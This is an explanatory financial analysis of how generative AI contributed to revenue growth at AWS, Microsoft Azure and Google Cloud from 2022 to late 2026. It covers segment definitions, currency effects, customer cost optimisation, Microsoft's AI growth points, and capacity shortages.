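# Generative AI and the revenue growth of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud since 2023

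## How cloud revenue is reported, and how fast it was growing before the AI boom

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud lead the market. The industry calls their owners hyperscalers because they run data centres on such a large scale. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, year-on-year revenue growth was 103% at Google Cloud, 48% at Azure and 39% at AWS (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*). Early in 2023 the rates were 28%, 27% and 16% respectively, and all three were falling.

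Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, spread through business in the years between and is the obvious explanation for the recovery. Testing that explanation needs care because the three growth rates measure different things, and there were other reasons for cloud growth to fall in 2022 and rise again later.

### What customers buy, and when it becomes revenue

The basic product is a virtual machine, a share of a server that a customer can start and stop at will and pays for by the hour or the second. The hyperscalers also sell storage, databases, networking and many other services, most of them also priced by use. In *Earnings Release FY22 Q1*, which covers July to September 2021, Microsoft attributed Azure's 50% growth to its "consumption-based services", and it gave the same reason for growth of 27% in early 2023. Revenue from such services follows use closely,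 so a customer that switches off half its machines in May usually pays less for that month.

Large customers also sign multi-year contracts, promising to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount. The provider records revenue as it delivers the services, and the undelivered part of the contract is its backlog, which accountants call remaining performance obligations. If a customer signs for $30 million over three years and uses $8 million of services in the first year, the provider then has $8 million of revenue and $22 million of backlog. On its October 2023 earnings call, Microsoft (2023) reported a commercial backlog of $212 billion and expected roughly 45% of it, about $95 billion, to become revenue within twelve months. That total includes Office subscriptions and other business contracts as well as Azure, so it is a poor forecast of Azure's revenue alone.

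### What each company's figure contains

AWS is the simplest case because Amazon reports it as a segment, a part of the company with its own published sales, costs and profit, alongside its North American and international segments. Amazon (2022) reported AWS sales of $18.4 billion for the first quarter of 2022.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, also reports a cloud segment, but it covers more than rented computing. Alphabet (2022) defines Google Cloud as Google Cloud Platform (the rented computing), the Workspace collaboration tools (such as business versions of Gmail and Docs) and other services for companies. The earnings releases do not report revenue for each part separately, which can hide differences in how fast the parts grow. In a hypothetical case where Workspace made up a third of the segment and grew 15% while the rest, the platform, grew 35%, the segment would grow about 28%.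 An outsider who used that figure for the platform would underestimate its growth by about seven percentage points.

For years, Azure's revenue was the hardest of the three to track because Microsoft published only a growth rate for "Azure and other cloud services". It gave no quarterly dollar figure for Azure itself until after mid-2025. Azure and other cloud services was part of a larger line, server products and cloud services, which also includes software that customers run on their own machines. That line was in turn part of the Intelligent Cloud segment. For October to December 2022, Microsoft (2023) reported growth of 31% for Azure and other cloud services, 20% for server products and cloud services, and 18% for Intelligent Cloud, whose revenue was $21.5 billion. The same release reported revenue of $27.1 billion for "Microsoft Cloud", up 22%. GeekWire explained that this separate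 grouping combines Azure with Office 365 Commercial, part of LinkedIn and other cloud revenue. Because it includes office software, the Microsoft Cloud total is not directly comparable with AWS's sales.

Even the Azure line includes more than metered computing. In October 2023 Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, described a "per-user business" within it, which sells device-management and security software priced per employee. This business had 259 million seats, and the number was growing 11% a year while revenue from the whole line grew 29%. Revenue per seat can change too, but the per-user business was very likely growing more slowly than metered computing.

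Amazon and Alphabet use the calendar year, while Microsoft's fiscal year starts in July. July to September 2026 is therefore the third quarter for Amazon and Alphabet, but Microsoft reports it in its *FY27 Q1* release. All quarters below are calendar quarters.

### How to read the growth rates

Year-on-year growth compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, which removes seasonal swings. AWS's sales rose 16%, from $18,441 million in the first quarter of 2022 to $21,354 million in the first quarter of 2023.

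Exchange rates distort that comparison for a company with customers abroad. If a German customer pays €100 in both years while the euro falls from $1.20 to $1.00, revenue in dollars drops from $120 to $100. Constant-currency growth is calculated by converting both years' revenue at the earlier year's rates, so in this example it would be zero. The correction was large in late 2022, when the dollar was strong. Microsoft calculated that exchange rates had reduced Intelligent Cloud's revenue by $1,078 million in the last quarter of that year, and that Azure had grown 38% in constant currency, compared with 31% in dollars.

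Exchange rates had little effect on AWS's reported growth, probably because AWS bills mostly in dollars. For the third quarter of 2022, Amazon (2022) reported growth of 27%, or 28% without currency effects. Amazon's later figures are consistent with this explanation. They show that exchange rates raised AWS's operating income by $478 million in that quarter, as one would expect if the strong dollar made foreign costs cheaper but barely changed sales.

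The effect of exchange rates on Google Cloud's growth is unknown. Alphabet (2023) gave constant-currency growth for the whole company in the last quarter of 2022 (7%, against 1% in dollars) but not for the cloud segment. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so the company-wide gap is a weak guide to the gap for cloud. The missing figure could change how Google Cloud ranks against Azure. Google Cloud grew 32% in dollars that quarter, while Azure grew 31% in dollars and 38% in constant currency. Without a constant-currency rate for Google Cloud, nobody outside Alphabet can compare the two properly.

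Companies and journalists also quote a run rate, which is the revenue of a short recent period scaled up to a year. Haranas quotes a run rate of $184 billion for AWS, which is its revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026 multiplied by four. A growing business's run rate is higher than its revenue over the past year. In the first quarter of 2022, AWS's run rate was $73.8 billion, while its sales over the previous twelve months were $67.1 billion.

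### The slowdown of 2022

The table shows AWS, Azure and Google Cloud in the first and last quarters of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023. The AWS figures come from Amazon. The Azure figures come from Microsoft (2022) for the first of these quarters, Microsoft for the second, and a copy of Microsoft's release in AIwire (2023) for the third. Google Cloud's revenues come from Alphabet, with the 2023 figure taken from its first-quarter release (Alphabet, 2023). Google Cloud's percentages are calculated from these revenues.

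| | Jan–Mar 2022 | Oct–Dec 2022 | Jan–Mar 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $18.4bn, up 37% | $21.4bn, up 20% | $21.4bn, up 16% |
| Azure | no revenue figure, up 46% (49% in constant currency) | no revenue figure, up 31% (38%) | no revenue figure, up 27% (31%) |
| Google Cloud | $5.8bn, up 44% | $7.3bn, up 32% | $7.5bn, up 28% |

Excluding currency effects, AWS's growth fell steadily from 40% in the last quarter of 2021 to 37%, 33%, 28%, 20% and 16% over the next five quarters. Azure's growth fell from 50% in the third quarter of 2021 to 40% in the second quarter of 2022, or 46% in constant currency, according to Microsoft.

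Some of this slowdown is arithmetic, because the same number of extra dollars is a smaller percentage of a bigger business. Google Cloud's revenue was $1,774 million higher than a year earlier in both the first and fourth quarters of 2022, but its growth rate fell from 44% to 32% between those quarters. In the first quarter of 2023, the gain was smaller, at $1,633 million, and growth was 28%.

The larger base explains less of the slowdown at AWS, where demand had also weakened. AWS's sales in the first quarter of 2022 were $4.9 billion higher than a year earlier. Another gain of that size would have meant growth of 27% in the first quarter of 2023. The actual gain was $2.9 billion, or 16%, and sales fell by $24 million from the last quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2023. The same check is impossible for Azure because Microsoft did not publish Azure's revenue.

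### Optimisation as a rival explanation

Customers had gone through their cloud bills and removed waste, which the industry calls optimisation. They switched off idle machines, moved to smaller ones, put old files in cheaper storage or accepted long commitments in exchange for lower prices. The providers' own products helped them. In April 2022 Amazon announced a version of its Aurora database that adjusts its capacity automatically, with savings of up to 90% for customers who had been paying all year for the capacity they needed in their busiest hour. When a customer switches to it and pays less for the same work, AWS's revenue falls by the amount saved.

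Customers had a good deal of excess cloud spending to cut. AWS had grown 34% a year over the two years to early 2022, when the pandemic brought what Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called "unusual growth". Computing's *Microsoft Q2 earnings* reports that in January 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that demand for Azure had begun to slow in December and that the company would spend the year optimising what existing customers spent. By April he was listing help for customers to "get the most value out of their digital spend" as the first of Microsoft's three priorities. Helping customers spend less can benefit a seller, because a customer who feels overcharged can take the next project elsewhere.

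Customers' commitments to future spending held up better than their current use. Microsoft's commercial backlog rose 29%, from $147 billion at the end of 2021 to $189 billion at the end of 2022, according to the figures accompanying its *Earnings Release FY23 Q2*. Azure's growth dropped sharply over the same year. The backlog covers far more than Azure, so this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with customers trimming their current bills without planning to leave.

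The end of optimisation can raise cloud growth even if AI adds no revenue. A customer might have a quarterly bill of $100 million and new projects that add $5 million every quarter. If the customer also cuts $5 million of waste each quarter for a year, the bill stays at $100 million and year-on-year growth falls to zero. Once there is no waste left to cut, the new projects still add $5 million a quarter, so the next four bills are $105 million, $110 million, $115 million and $120 million, and the provider's year-on-year growth from this customer rises from 5% to 10%, 15% and then 20%.

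A recovery that began in late 2023 or in 2024 could therefore owe a lot to customers who had finished cutting their spending. In the example, growth stops rising in the fifth quarter, at 19%, because the comparison is now with a bill that was itself growing again. The end of optimisation can bring growth back towards its earlier pace over about a year, but it cannot keep raising growth for several years or hold it well above the pace that new projects would set on their own. The timing is also imprecise, because customers did not all stop at once. In October 2023 Hood still described optimisation in Azure as similar to the quarter before, without giving its size.

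### ChatGPT and the routes from AI to a cloud bill

OpenAI, an AI developer in San Francisco, released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. AWS's growth had by then fallen from 40% to 28%, and the slowdown continued after the release. Nadella saw demand for Azure weaken in December, and all three businesses grew more slowly in the first quarter of 2023 than in the quarter before. In the January 2023 results, Nadella said that the "next major wave of computing" was being born, but its effect was not yet visible in the three businesses' total revenue.

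The way AI use turns into revenue helps explain the delay. Cloud providers earn this revenue when someone rents their machines. A developer first needs the machines for training, which builds a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts its training data well. Training can occupy thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once) for weeks or months, so a few developers run up very large bills before their models have any users.

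Once a model is in service, answering each question takes processor time. Engineers call this stage inference, and its cost rises with use, whether or not the users pay. OpenAI ran ChatGPT on Azure, so even its free users created work for Microsoft's data centres. A cloud company can also sell other businesses direct access to a model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI Service, which more than 18,000 organisations were using by October 2023, including some that were new to Azure. Hood credited part of that quarter's better-than-expected growth to extra GPU capacity, so AI revenue also depends on how quickly a provider can install chips.

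The remaining, less direct route is through the other cloud services that AI applications need. A company that builds a customer-service assistant on a rented model has to store its product manuals and customer records where the model can reach them, and it also needs databases, networking and ordinary servers. Haranas quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, arguing in 2026 that customers want AI to run close to their data and that AI work therefore pulls "the rest of the business along" with it. Garman has a commercial interest in this argument, since AWS already holds more customers' data than its rivals and gains most if the argument is right. The mechanism is still plausible, but it is hard to measure. A database query from a chatbot looks much like any other query on the bill, so a count of AI revenue that covers only models and the chips they run on will leave it out.

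Office software also complicates the comparison. Google includes sales of the AI assistant in Workspace in Google Cloud's revenue, while Microsoft counts sales of Copilot, its assistant for Word and Excel, in its Office business, so they don't add to Azure's growth.

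## 2023 to mid-2025: Microsoft reports AI growth first, Google turns a profit, AWS recovers

In these years, only Microsoft regularly quantified AI's contribution to its cloud growth. On each earnings call from October 2023 to April 2025, CFO Amy Hood said how many percentage points of Azure's growth came from AI services. Amazon and Alphabet described their AI revenue less precisely, so the evidence about them is weaker.

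### Azure's AI points

The table gives Hood's figures, with constant-currency growth in brackets. The last column is what remains after subtracting the AI points.

| Quarter | Azure growth | AI points | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Sep 2023 | 29% (28%) | about 3 | 26 (25) |
| Oct–Dec 2023 | 30% (28%) | 6 | 24 (22) |
| Jan–Mar 2024 | 31% (31%) | 7 | 24 (24) |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | 29% (30%) | 8 | 21 (22) |
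| Jul–Sep 2024 (new definition of Azure) | 33% (34%) | about 12 | 21 (22) |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 31% (31%) | 13 | 18 (18) |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 33% (35%) | 16 | 17 (19) |

The calculation behind the third column is:

AI points = 100 × (AI revenue now − AI revenue a year ago) ÷ total Azure revenue a year ago

Microsoft (2024) reported that Azure's revenue grew 29% year over year in April to June 2024. AI services contributed 8 percentage points, a little over a quarter of the growth. The size of the AI business is still unknown at this stage. If Azure's total revenue was 100 a year earlier, AI revenue rose by 8, which could mean a rise from 2 to 10 or from 20 to 28.

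Microsoft's figures for one quarter, October to December 2024, allow an estimate of AI's share of Azure revenue. Microsoft (2025) reported that AI contributed 13 percentage points of Azure's growth and that AI services had grown 157%. If Azure's revenue a year earlier is set at 100, AI revenue must have been about 8.3 then, since 157% of 8.3 is 13, and it had risen to about 21.3. Total revenue was 131, so AI services made up roughly 16% of Azure. The other services grew from 91.7 to 109.7, or almost 20%. This is slightly more than the 18 in the table because the table measures their gain against all of Azure's earlier revenue, including AI.

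The jump from 8 to 12 points in the middle of the table is mostly due to a change of definition. NBC Los Angeles' *Microsoft revamps reporting structure to give better visibility into cloud consumption revenue* explains that Microsoft removed the Power BI analytics tool and the per-user security and device-management business from the Azure growth figure, and added some revenue from search and news advertising. Microsoft made the change in its *FY25 Investor Metrics* (2024), a presentation filed on 21 August 2024. When Microsoft (2024) reported the next quarter's results, Hood described the 12 points as "similar to last quarter", so the June figure would also have been about 12 under the new definition.

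A smaller year-earlier base can produce that difference without any extra AI sales. If the AI revenue added over the year stayed the same, the base must have shrunk by about a third for the points to rise from 8 to 12. Some of the advertising revenue that moved in may also have counted as AI, in which case the base shrank by less.

The new definition also raised Azure's total growth, because the products it removed were growing more slowly. Microsoft's guidance implied that growth in the June 2024 quarter, 30% in constant currency on the old basis, was 34% or 35% on the new one. Azure's growth barely accelerated between late 2023 and early 2025, although the table shows it rising from 28% to 35%. Growth went from 28% to 30% on the old basis, and then from 34% or 35% to 35% on the new one.

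Over the same period, AI contributed more points to Azure's growth, offsetting a shrinking contribution from everything else. This counts against the theory that the end of optimisation lifted Azure. Such a lift is most plausible in the March 2024 quarter, when Microsoft (2024) reported stronger than expected demand for non-AI services across industries. But that quarter included a leap day, which adds about 1% to a quarter's revenue, or more than a point to Azure's growth. Hood said that growth in the next quarter was unchanged after adjusting for the extra day.

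### Why the points are not AI's effect on growth

AI points count only sales of products that Microsoft classes as AI, and the remainder column doesn't show how fast Azure would have grown without AI. SiliconANGLE (2024) expected the AI contribution to become an increasingly important number for investors, but warned that it was "unclear" what Microsoft's reporting really showed.

Some of the remainder may be spending on databases and storage for AI projects. Microsoft (2024) counted 53,000 Azure AI customers in January 2024, more than a third of them new to Azure within the past year. Whatever these new customers spent on databases and storage was new revenue for Azure, though some would presumably have joined without the AI services. By July 2024, half of the customers using Azure's AI services also used one of its data services. That overlap shows little about AI's effect, because Microsoft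 reported that 73% of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue, already used at least three of its data products in 2023.

OpenAI is the clearest case. Nadella said in April 2025 that ChatGPT runs on ordinary databases, storage and processors as well as AI chips. Microsoft probably classed those services as non-AI, in which case part of the remainder existed only because of ChatGPT.

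AI can also replace other spending. A company with a fixed cloud budget might pay for a chatbot by postponing the move of an old accounting system to Azure. Microsoft would record the chatbot as AI growth, but Azure's total revenue might not change. Something similar happened in Microsoft's sales operation. In the summer of 2024, Microsoft changed how it sold to customers reached mainly through partners, to balance AI projects against older work. Non-AI growth then fell short of expectations in the last quarter of the year, and Hood blamed the execution of that change. Nadella defended the priority, saying, "You would rather win the new than just protect the past." Microsoft's pursuit of AI therefore caused some of the four-point drop in the remainder that quarter.

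Finally, AI may have taken capacity from other work, since space filled with GPUs cannot hold general-purpose servers. Hood said in January 2025 that Microsoft had been "short power and space" and was building partly to catch up with the needs of its ordinary cloud business. She did not say how many sales of ordinary computing Microsoft had lost because AI was using the capacity, and the shortages she described were mainly in AI capacity.

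Those shortages directly affected how many percentage points AI added to Azure's growth. In October 2024 Hood expected that contribution not to increase in the next quarter because outside suppliers were delivering some capacity late. Microsoft then brought some deliveries forward "even by weeks", and AI revenue exceeded expectations. While such shortages last, demand could be much higher than AI revenue indicates.

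### The $10 billion and $13 billion run rates

Microsoft also published a dollar figure for AI, but it covered a different set of products. In October 2024 the company said its "AI business" was on track to pass a run rate of $10 billion in the following quarter. In January 2025 it put the run rate at more than $13 billion, up 175% in a year, which implies about $4.7 billion at the end of 2023.

The AI business evidently includes products outside Azure. Hood described the $10 billion as coming from "inference and our apps", and Nadella named GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for Office. When an analyst asked in January why the figure had beaten forecasts, Hood credited both Azure and better Copilot sales, which don't count toward Azure's revenue. Dividing $13 billion by Azure's revenue would therefore overstate AI's share of that revenue.

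Azure probably still accounted for most of it. Its revenue averaged about $19 billion a quarter in the year to June 2025 and was probably nearer $18 billion in the December quarter. At 16% of that, AI services would have brought in $2.9 billion, or $11.5 billion a year. This estimate assumes that Microsoft defined AI services the same way in both disclosures.

It is less clear whether the $13 billion included OpenAI's own spending. Nadella said the revenue was "all inference" and that Microsoft was turning away customers who only wanted to rent GPUs for training. Taken literally, that excludes whatever OpenAI paid to train its models on Azure. The total could still include what OpenAI paid to run ChatGPT, which Nadella listed among the successful AI products running in Microsoft's cloud, but he did not say whether it did. In April 2025, UBS analyst Karl Keirstead asked whether a surge in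 ChatGPT use had lifted AI's contribution to Azure's growth, and Hood answered without mentioning OpenAI.

The omission matters because Microsoft was also one of OpenAI's main investors, with a commitment that Hood put at $13 billion. To the extent that OpenAI paid its Azure bills from that money, Microsoft's AI revenue came from its own investment. OpenAI also made large commitments to future spending. Microsoft's commercial backlog rose from $259 billion to $298 billion in the last quarter of 2024, according to its *Earnings Release FY25 Q4*, and Hood attributed that quarter's jump in new contracts to OpenAI's commitments.

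### The end of the series

The last figure, 16 points, came on the April 2025 call. Keirstead treated it as the highlight of the quarter, but Hood corrected him. Azure had grown 35% in constant currency, above the forecast of 31% to 32%, and most of the difference came from non-AI services. Microsoft (2025) had already planned for more AI revenue as new capacity opened, so AI's contribution to growth could rise by three points without doing much to push Azure above the forecast.

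Later in the call, Hood said it was "getting harder and harder to separate" AI work from other work, since both use GPUs, ordinary processors, storage and networks. She explained that Microsoft had published the split so that investors could see its heavy capital spending turning into revenue, and encouraged them to look at Azure as a whole.

Three months later, Microsoft (2025) reported Azure growth of 39% for April to June 2025 but no longer gave the number of percentage points that came from AI. It instead disclosed Azure's annual revenue, which was more than $75 billion for the year to June, up 34%. Hood said that AI services had performed roughly as expected and credited the faster quarterly growth to "our core infrastructure business", mainly its largest customers.

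Hood's technical reason is fair, since ChatGPT relies on a lot of ordinary computing. But the series ended just as Azure's growth jumped by four percentage points in constant currency, which makes that jump hard to interpret. Microsoft's largest customers included AI developers, which also buy ordinary processors and databases, so growth in "core infrastructure" could have come from them, from companies moving old systems to the cloud, or from both.

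### Google Cloud's first profits

Google Cloud reached a turning point when it became profitable. The next table compares the quarterly results Alphabet reported for Google Cloud with those Amazon reported for AWS. Operating profit is revenue minus running costs, which include each year's share of the cost of equipment.

| Quarter | Google Cloud revenue | Google Cloud operating profit | AWS revenue |
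|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2023 | $7.5bn, up 28% | $0.2bn | $21.4bn, up 16% |
| Apr–Jun 2023 | $8.0bn, up 28% | $0.4bn | $22.1bn, up 12% |
| Jul–Sep 2023 | $8.4bn, up 22% | $0.3bn | $23.1bn, up 12% |
| Oct–Dec 2023 | $9.2bn, up 26% | $0.9bn | $24.2bn, up 13% |
| Jan–Mar 2024 | $9.6bn, up 28% | $0.9bn | $25.0bn, up 17% |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | $10.3bn, up 29% | $1.2bn | $26.3bn, up 19% |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | $11.4bn, up 35% | $1.9bn | $27.5bn, up 19% |
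| Oct–Dec 2024 | $12.0bn, up 30% | $2.1bn | $28.8bn, up 19% |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | $12.3bn, up 28% | $2.2bn | $29.3bn, up 17% |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | $13.6bn, up 32% | $2.8bn | $30.9bn, up 17% |

Google Cloud's first profit, $191 million in early 2023, followed a loss of $706 million a year earlier. AI demand probably doesn't explain the profit, because Google Cloud's growth was still slowing and fell to a low of 22% two quarters later. Alphabet was cutting costs, and in January 2023 it announced 12,000 job cuts across the company.

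Alphabet also changed its accounting at the start of 2023, when it began to assume that its servers would last six years instead of four. Under the new assumption, a $12,000 server adds $2,000 a year to recorded costs instead of $3,000. Together with a smaller change for network equipment, this reduced Alphabet's costs by $988 million in the first quarter. Alphabet did not divide the saving between its businesses, but a fifth of it would have been enough to account for Google Cloud's entire profit that quarter.

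Alphabet also changed how it allocates shared costs. Under the new method, Google Cloud's loss in the last quarter of 2022 was $186 million, down from the $480 million originally reported. On a like-for-like basis, its result improved by $377 million the following quarter. Comparing the new profit with the original loss overstates the improvement at $671 million.

Google assumed longer server lives in both 2023 and 2024, so that change cannot explain much of the later growth in Google Cloud's quarterly operating profit, from $191 million in early 2023 to $900 million a year later and $2.2 billion in early 2025. Google Cloud was keeping more of each additional dollar of revenue as profit. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, its revenue grew by $2.7 billion and its operating profit by $1.3 billion.

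AI probably contributed more to Google Cloud's revenue than to its profit. In July 2024 Alphabet said that AI computing and generative AI products had brought Google Cloud "billions" of dollars since the start of the year. The segment's revenue for that half-year was $19.9 billion, so even $2 billion would have been a tenth of it. Growth reached 35% in the following quarter. At Microsoft, though, the gross margin of Microsoft Cloud fell three points in the year to March 2025, to 69%, which Hood attributed to the expansion of AI infrastructure. If AI affected Google's costs in a similar way, Google Cloud's rising profitability came more from scale and restraint elsewhere in the business than from AI sales.

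By early 2025 Google was also short of capacity. Google Cloud's revenue growth fell to 30% in the last quarter of 2024, and Alphabet told investors in February that it had ended the year with more demand than it could meet.

### AWS recovers from 12%

AWS's growth fell furthest, to 12% in the second and third quarters of 2023. It rose to 19% by the second quarter of 2024 and then stopped rising. One would expect a recovery to level off like this, after about a year, when customers finish optimising their bills. In dollars, AWS's growth was nearly as large as in early 2022. Revenue in the last quarter of 2024 was $4.6 billion higher than a year earlier, compared with a gain of $4.9 billion in early 2022.

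In October 2024 Andy Jassy said that AWS's AI business had a run rate of several billion dollars and was growing by more than 100% a year. If the run rate was $4 billion and had doubled in a year, the extra $2 billion would have added about two points to AWS's growth, since AWS's total run rate a year earlier was $92 billion. On that assumption, AI accounts for only a small part of the recovery from 12% to 19% growth.

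AWS opened Bedrock to all customers in September 2023. It is AWS's main product for businesses that want to use generative AI without building their own models. Bedrock gives access to models from several developers, including Anthropic, Meta and Amazon itself, through a single connection. A customer's software sends a request to the chosen model, which AWS runs on its own machines, and the customer pays by the amount of text sent and received. Customers who need guaranteed speed can instead reserve capacity by the hour.

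Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was central to the plan. Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in the company, completed that investment in March 2024 and committed another $4 billion that November. In return, Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips and made AWS its main cloud provider and later its main training partner. Amazon could expect revenue from Anthropic's computing bills and from Bedrock customers who wanted Claude. Anthropic, as a demanding user, would also help Amazon improve Trainium, and Amazon hoped the chips would reduce its dependence on Nvidia, the dominant supplier of GPUs.

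Anthropic's spending at AWS counts as AWS revenue, though Amazon's investment in Anthropic does not. If Anthropic used $1 billion of Amazon's money to rent AWS machines, AWS's sales would rise by $1 billion. Sales of Claude to other businesses through Bedrock are better evidence of outside demand, but Amazon did not publish them separately.

Critics saw all this as AWS catching up with Microsoft, which had OpenAI's models and ChatGPT's computing work from the start. The criticism seemed right in mid-2025, when AWS grew 17% while Azure grew 39% and Google Cloud 32%.

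Jassy replied that percentage growth rates make smaller businesses look better, and in July 2025 he put the second-largest provider at about 65% of AWS's size. In the year to June 2025, AWS's revenue grew by $17.8 billion, or 18%, to $116.4 billion. Azure's grew by about $19 billion, or 34%, to $75 billion. The same gain would have been only 19% growth on AWS's base, so the difference in size accounts for nearly all of the gap in annual growth rates. It does not explain why AWS, with far more existing customers to sell to, added slightly less revenue than Azure.

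Amazon also defended AWS's growth by citing a shortage of capacity. Jassy said in February 2025 that AWS could have grown faster with more capacity, and he mentioned slow deliveries of chips from outside suppliers and limited electricity. But Microsoft was short of capacity through the same period and still added more revenue. The shortage could explain AWS's smaller gain only if it was worse at AWS than at Azure, and neither company published the figures needed to compare them.

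## Mid-2025 to late 2026: growth accelerates at all three

Growth sped up at all three businesses after mid-2025, most of all at Google Cloud. The latest AWS and Azure results in the table come from Amazon and Microsoft, and the latest Google Cloud results come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). AWS's 37% comes from D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). Google Cloud's earlier rates come from Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*, Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) and, for the June 2026 quarter, *Q2 2026 earnings call* by Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026).

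| Quarter | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2025 | $30.9bn, up 17% | up 39% | $13.6bn, up 32% |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | $33.0bn, up 20% | $22.4bn, up about 40% | $15.2bn, up 34% |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | up between 20% and 37% | up about 40% | up between 34% and 63% |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | up between 20% and 37% | up about 40% | over $20bn, up 63% |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | about $42bn, up 37% | up 43% | $24.8bn, up 82% |
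| Jul–Sep 2026 | $46.0bn, up 39% | $33.2bn, up 48% | $30.7bn, up 103% |

The ranges and approximate rates are estimates. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's October earnings call, states that AWS's growth rose for six quarters in a row. The two missing rates must therefore lie between 20% and 37%. Google Cloud's growth also rose in both of those quarters. Azure's 40% is the average for the first three quarters of the fiscal year, implied by growth of 41% for the full year and 43% in the last quarter.

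Google Cloud, the smallest of the three businesses, added the most revenue in the year to the September 2026 quarter. Its quarterly revenue was $15.5 billion higher than a year earlier, compared with gains of $13.0 billion at AWS and $10.8 billion at Azure. In mid-2025 Jassy could argue that percentage growth rates made AWS's smaller rivals look stronger than they were, but that argument no longer works against Google.

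### Azure passes $100 billion

On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported that Azure's revenue had passed $100 billion in the fiscal year to June, up 41%. That growth, on the previous year's "more than $75 billion", puts the total near $106 billion. In October the company gave Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Outsiders can now compare Azure with AWS in dollars every quarter, if Microsoft keeps publishing the figure.

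AI's share of that revenue is harder to track than it was in 2024. Microsoft no longer publishes how many percentage points AI adds to Azure's growth. In April 2026 it put the annual run rate of its AI business at $37 billion, up 123%, which implies about $16.6 billion a year earlier. Nadella and Hood gave no newer figure in their prepared remarks in July, and the business highlights in the October release don't include one.

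The run rate allows a rough check on AI's share of Azure's growth. Azure's 40% growth added roughly $30 billion to its run rate over the same year, while the AI business added about $20 billion. If the whole AI business were inside Azure, it would account for around two-thirds of Azure's growth. The real share is probably lower, because the AI business also includes Copilot products that Microsoft sells outside Azure. It could be higher if Microsoft still excludes training revenue from the AI figure, as Nadella's "all inference" remark in 2024 implied it did then.

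In June 2026 Microsoft began charging for GitHub Copilot by usage. Hood said customers then used it more than expected, which added to Azure's growth that quarter.

In October 2025 OpenAI, Microsoft's largest AI customer, contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. That commitment is far larger than the spending included in any of the figures above. Microsoft's commercial backlog rose 84% in the year to June 2026, to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI. Those percentages imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $218 billion of the increase of about $310 billion. Three months later the backlog was almost unchanged, at $677 billion.

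Azure had recorded little of this money as revenue by then. In July Hood expected only about 30% of the whole commercial backlog to become revenue within twelve months.

### When supply sets the growth rate

A cloud provider normally keeps spare machines, so its revenue rises as soon as customers want more computing. When capacity is constrained, it has no spare machines, and revenue can grow only if it installs more hardware, gets more work out of the hardware it has, or charges more.

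Suppose customers are already waiting for a new data hall that will earn $100 million a month. If it opens on 1 July, it adds $300 million to September-quarter revenue. If late electrical equipment delays the opening by two months, the hall adds only $100 million, and the provider reports slower growth even though demand is the same.

Microsoft had long been in this position. Hood told investors, "We know we're behind." She had expected the shortage to ease during the fiscal year that began in July 2025, but Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that she had dropped that forecast by October.

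Hood's account of the June 2026 quarter shows how closely revenue followed supply. Microsoft had got more work out of existing processors and shortened the wait between receiving equipment and switching it on. For new GPUs in its largest regions, it had cut that wait by nearly half over the year. Hood said the extra capacity was "quickly monetized", and Azure beat expectations. She forecast growth of about 45% for the next quarter, and Azure grew 48%. The three extra points are worth about $670 million on the year-earlier revenue of $22.4 billion, or roughly two days of Azure's sales.

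Azure's acceleration is therefore weak evidence that demand accelerated. Some of the growth in 2026 may have come from customers who had wanted the capacity in 2025. Nadella said in July that Microsoft had added another gigawatt of capacity in the quarter and was on course to roughly double its total in two years. Doubling in two years means growth of 41% a year, which is also how fast Azure grew in fiscal 2026. The match is partly luck, since the same data centres run Microsoft's own products and newer chips do more work with the same power. Still, a business that sells nearly everything it can install should grow about as fast as its capacity.

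Higher prices may have contributed too. Hood cited spot-market prices, which customers pay to rent machines without a long contract, as a sign of the shortage. She also said newer contracts could reflect the rising cost of components. She did not separate the effect of higher prices from that of extra computing.

### Google Cloud doubles in a year

Google Cloud's growth rate tripled in four quarters, from 34% to 103%. Pichai credited the June quarter's 82% growth to demand for AI infrastructure (the machines that customers rent) and AI solutions (the models and tools that Google runs on them), and he gave the same explanation in October. But Alphabet doesn't publish revenue for either category, and since June the total has also included a new business, selling Google's custom AI chips to customers who install them in their own buildings.

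Rented computing was probably the largest source of Google Cloud's growth. Its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, described Google Cloud Platform as the strongest contributor and the source of the "vast majority" of revenue (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*). This rules out Workspace as the main cause, but it doesn't show how much came from AI because the platform also includes ordinary computing. Quartz listed new business from OpenAI and Meta among the reasons for growth in late 2025, along with a partnership under which Anthropic would use Google's TPUs, which suggests that demand for rented AI machines was important.

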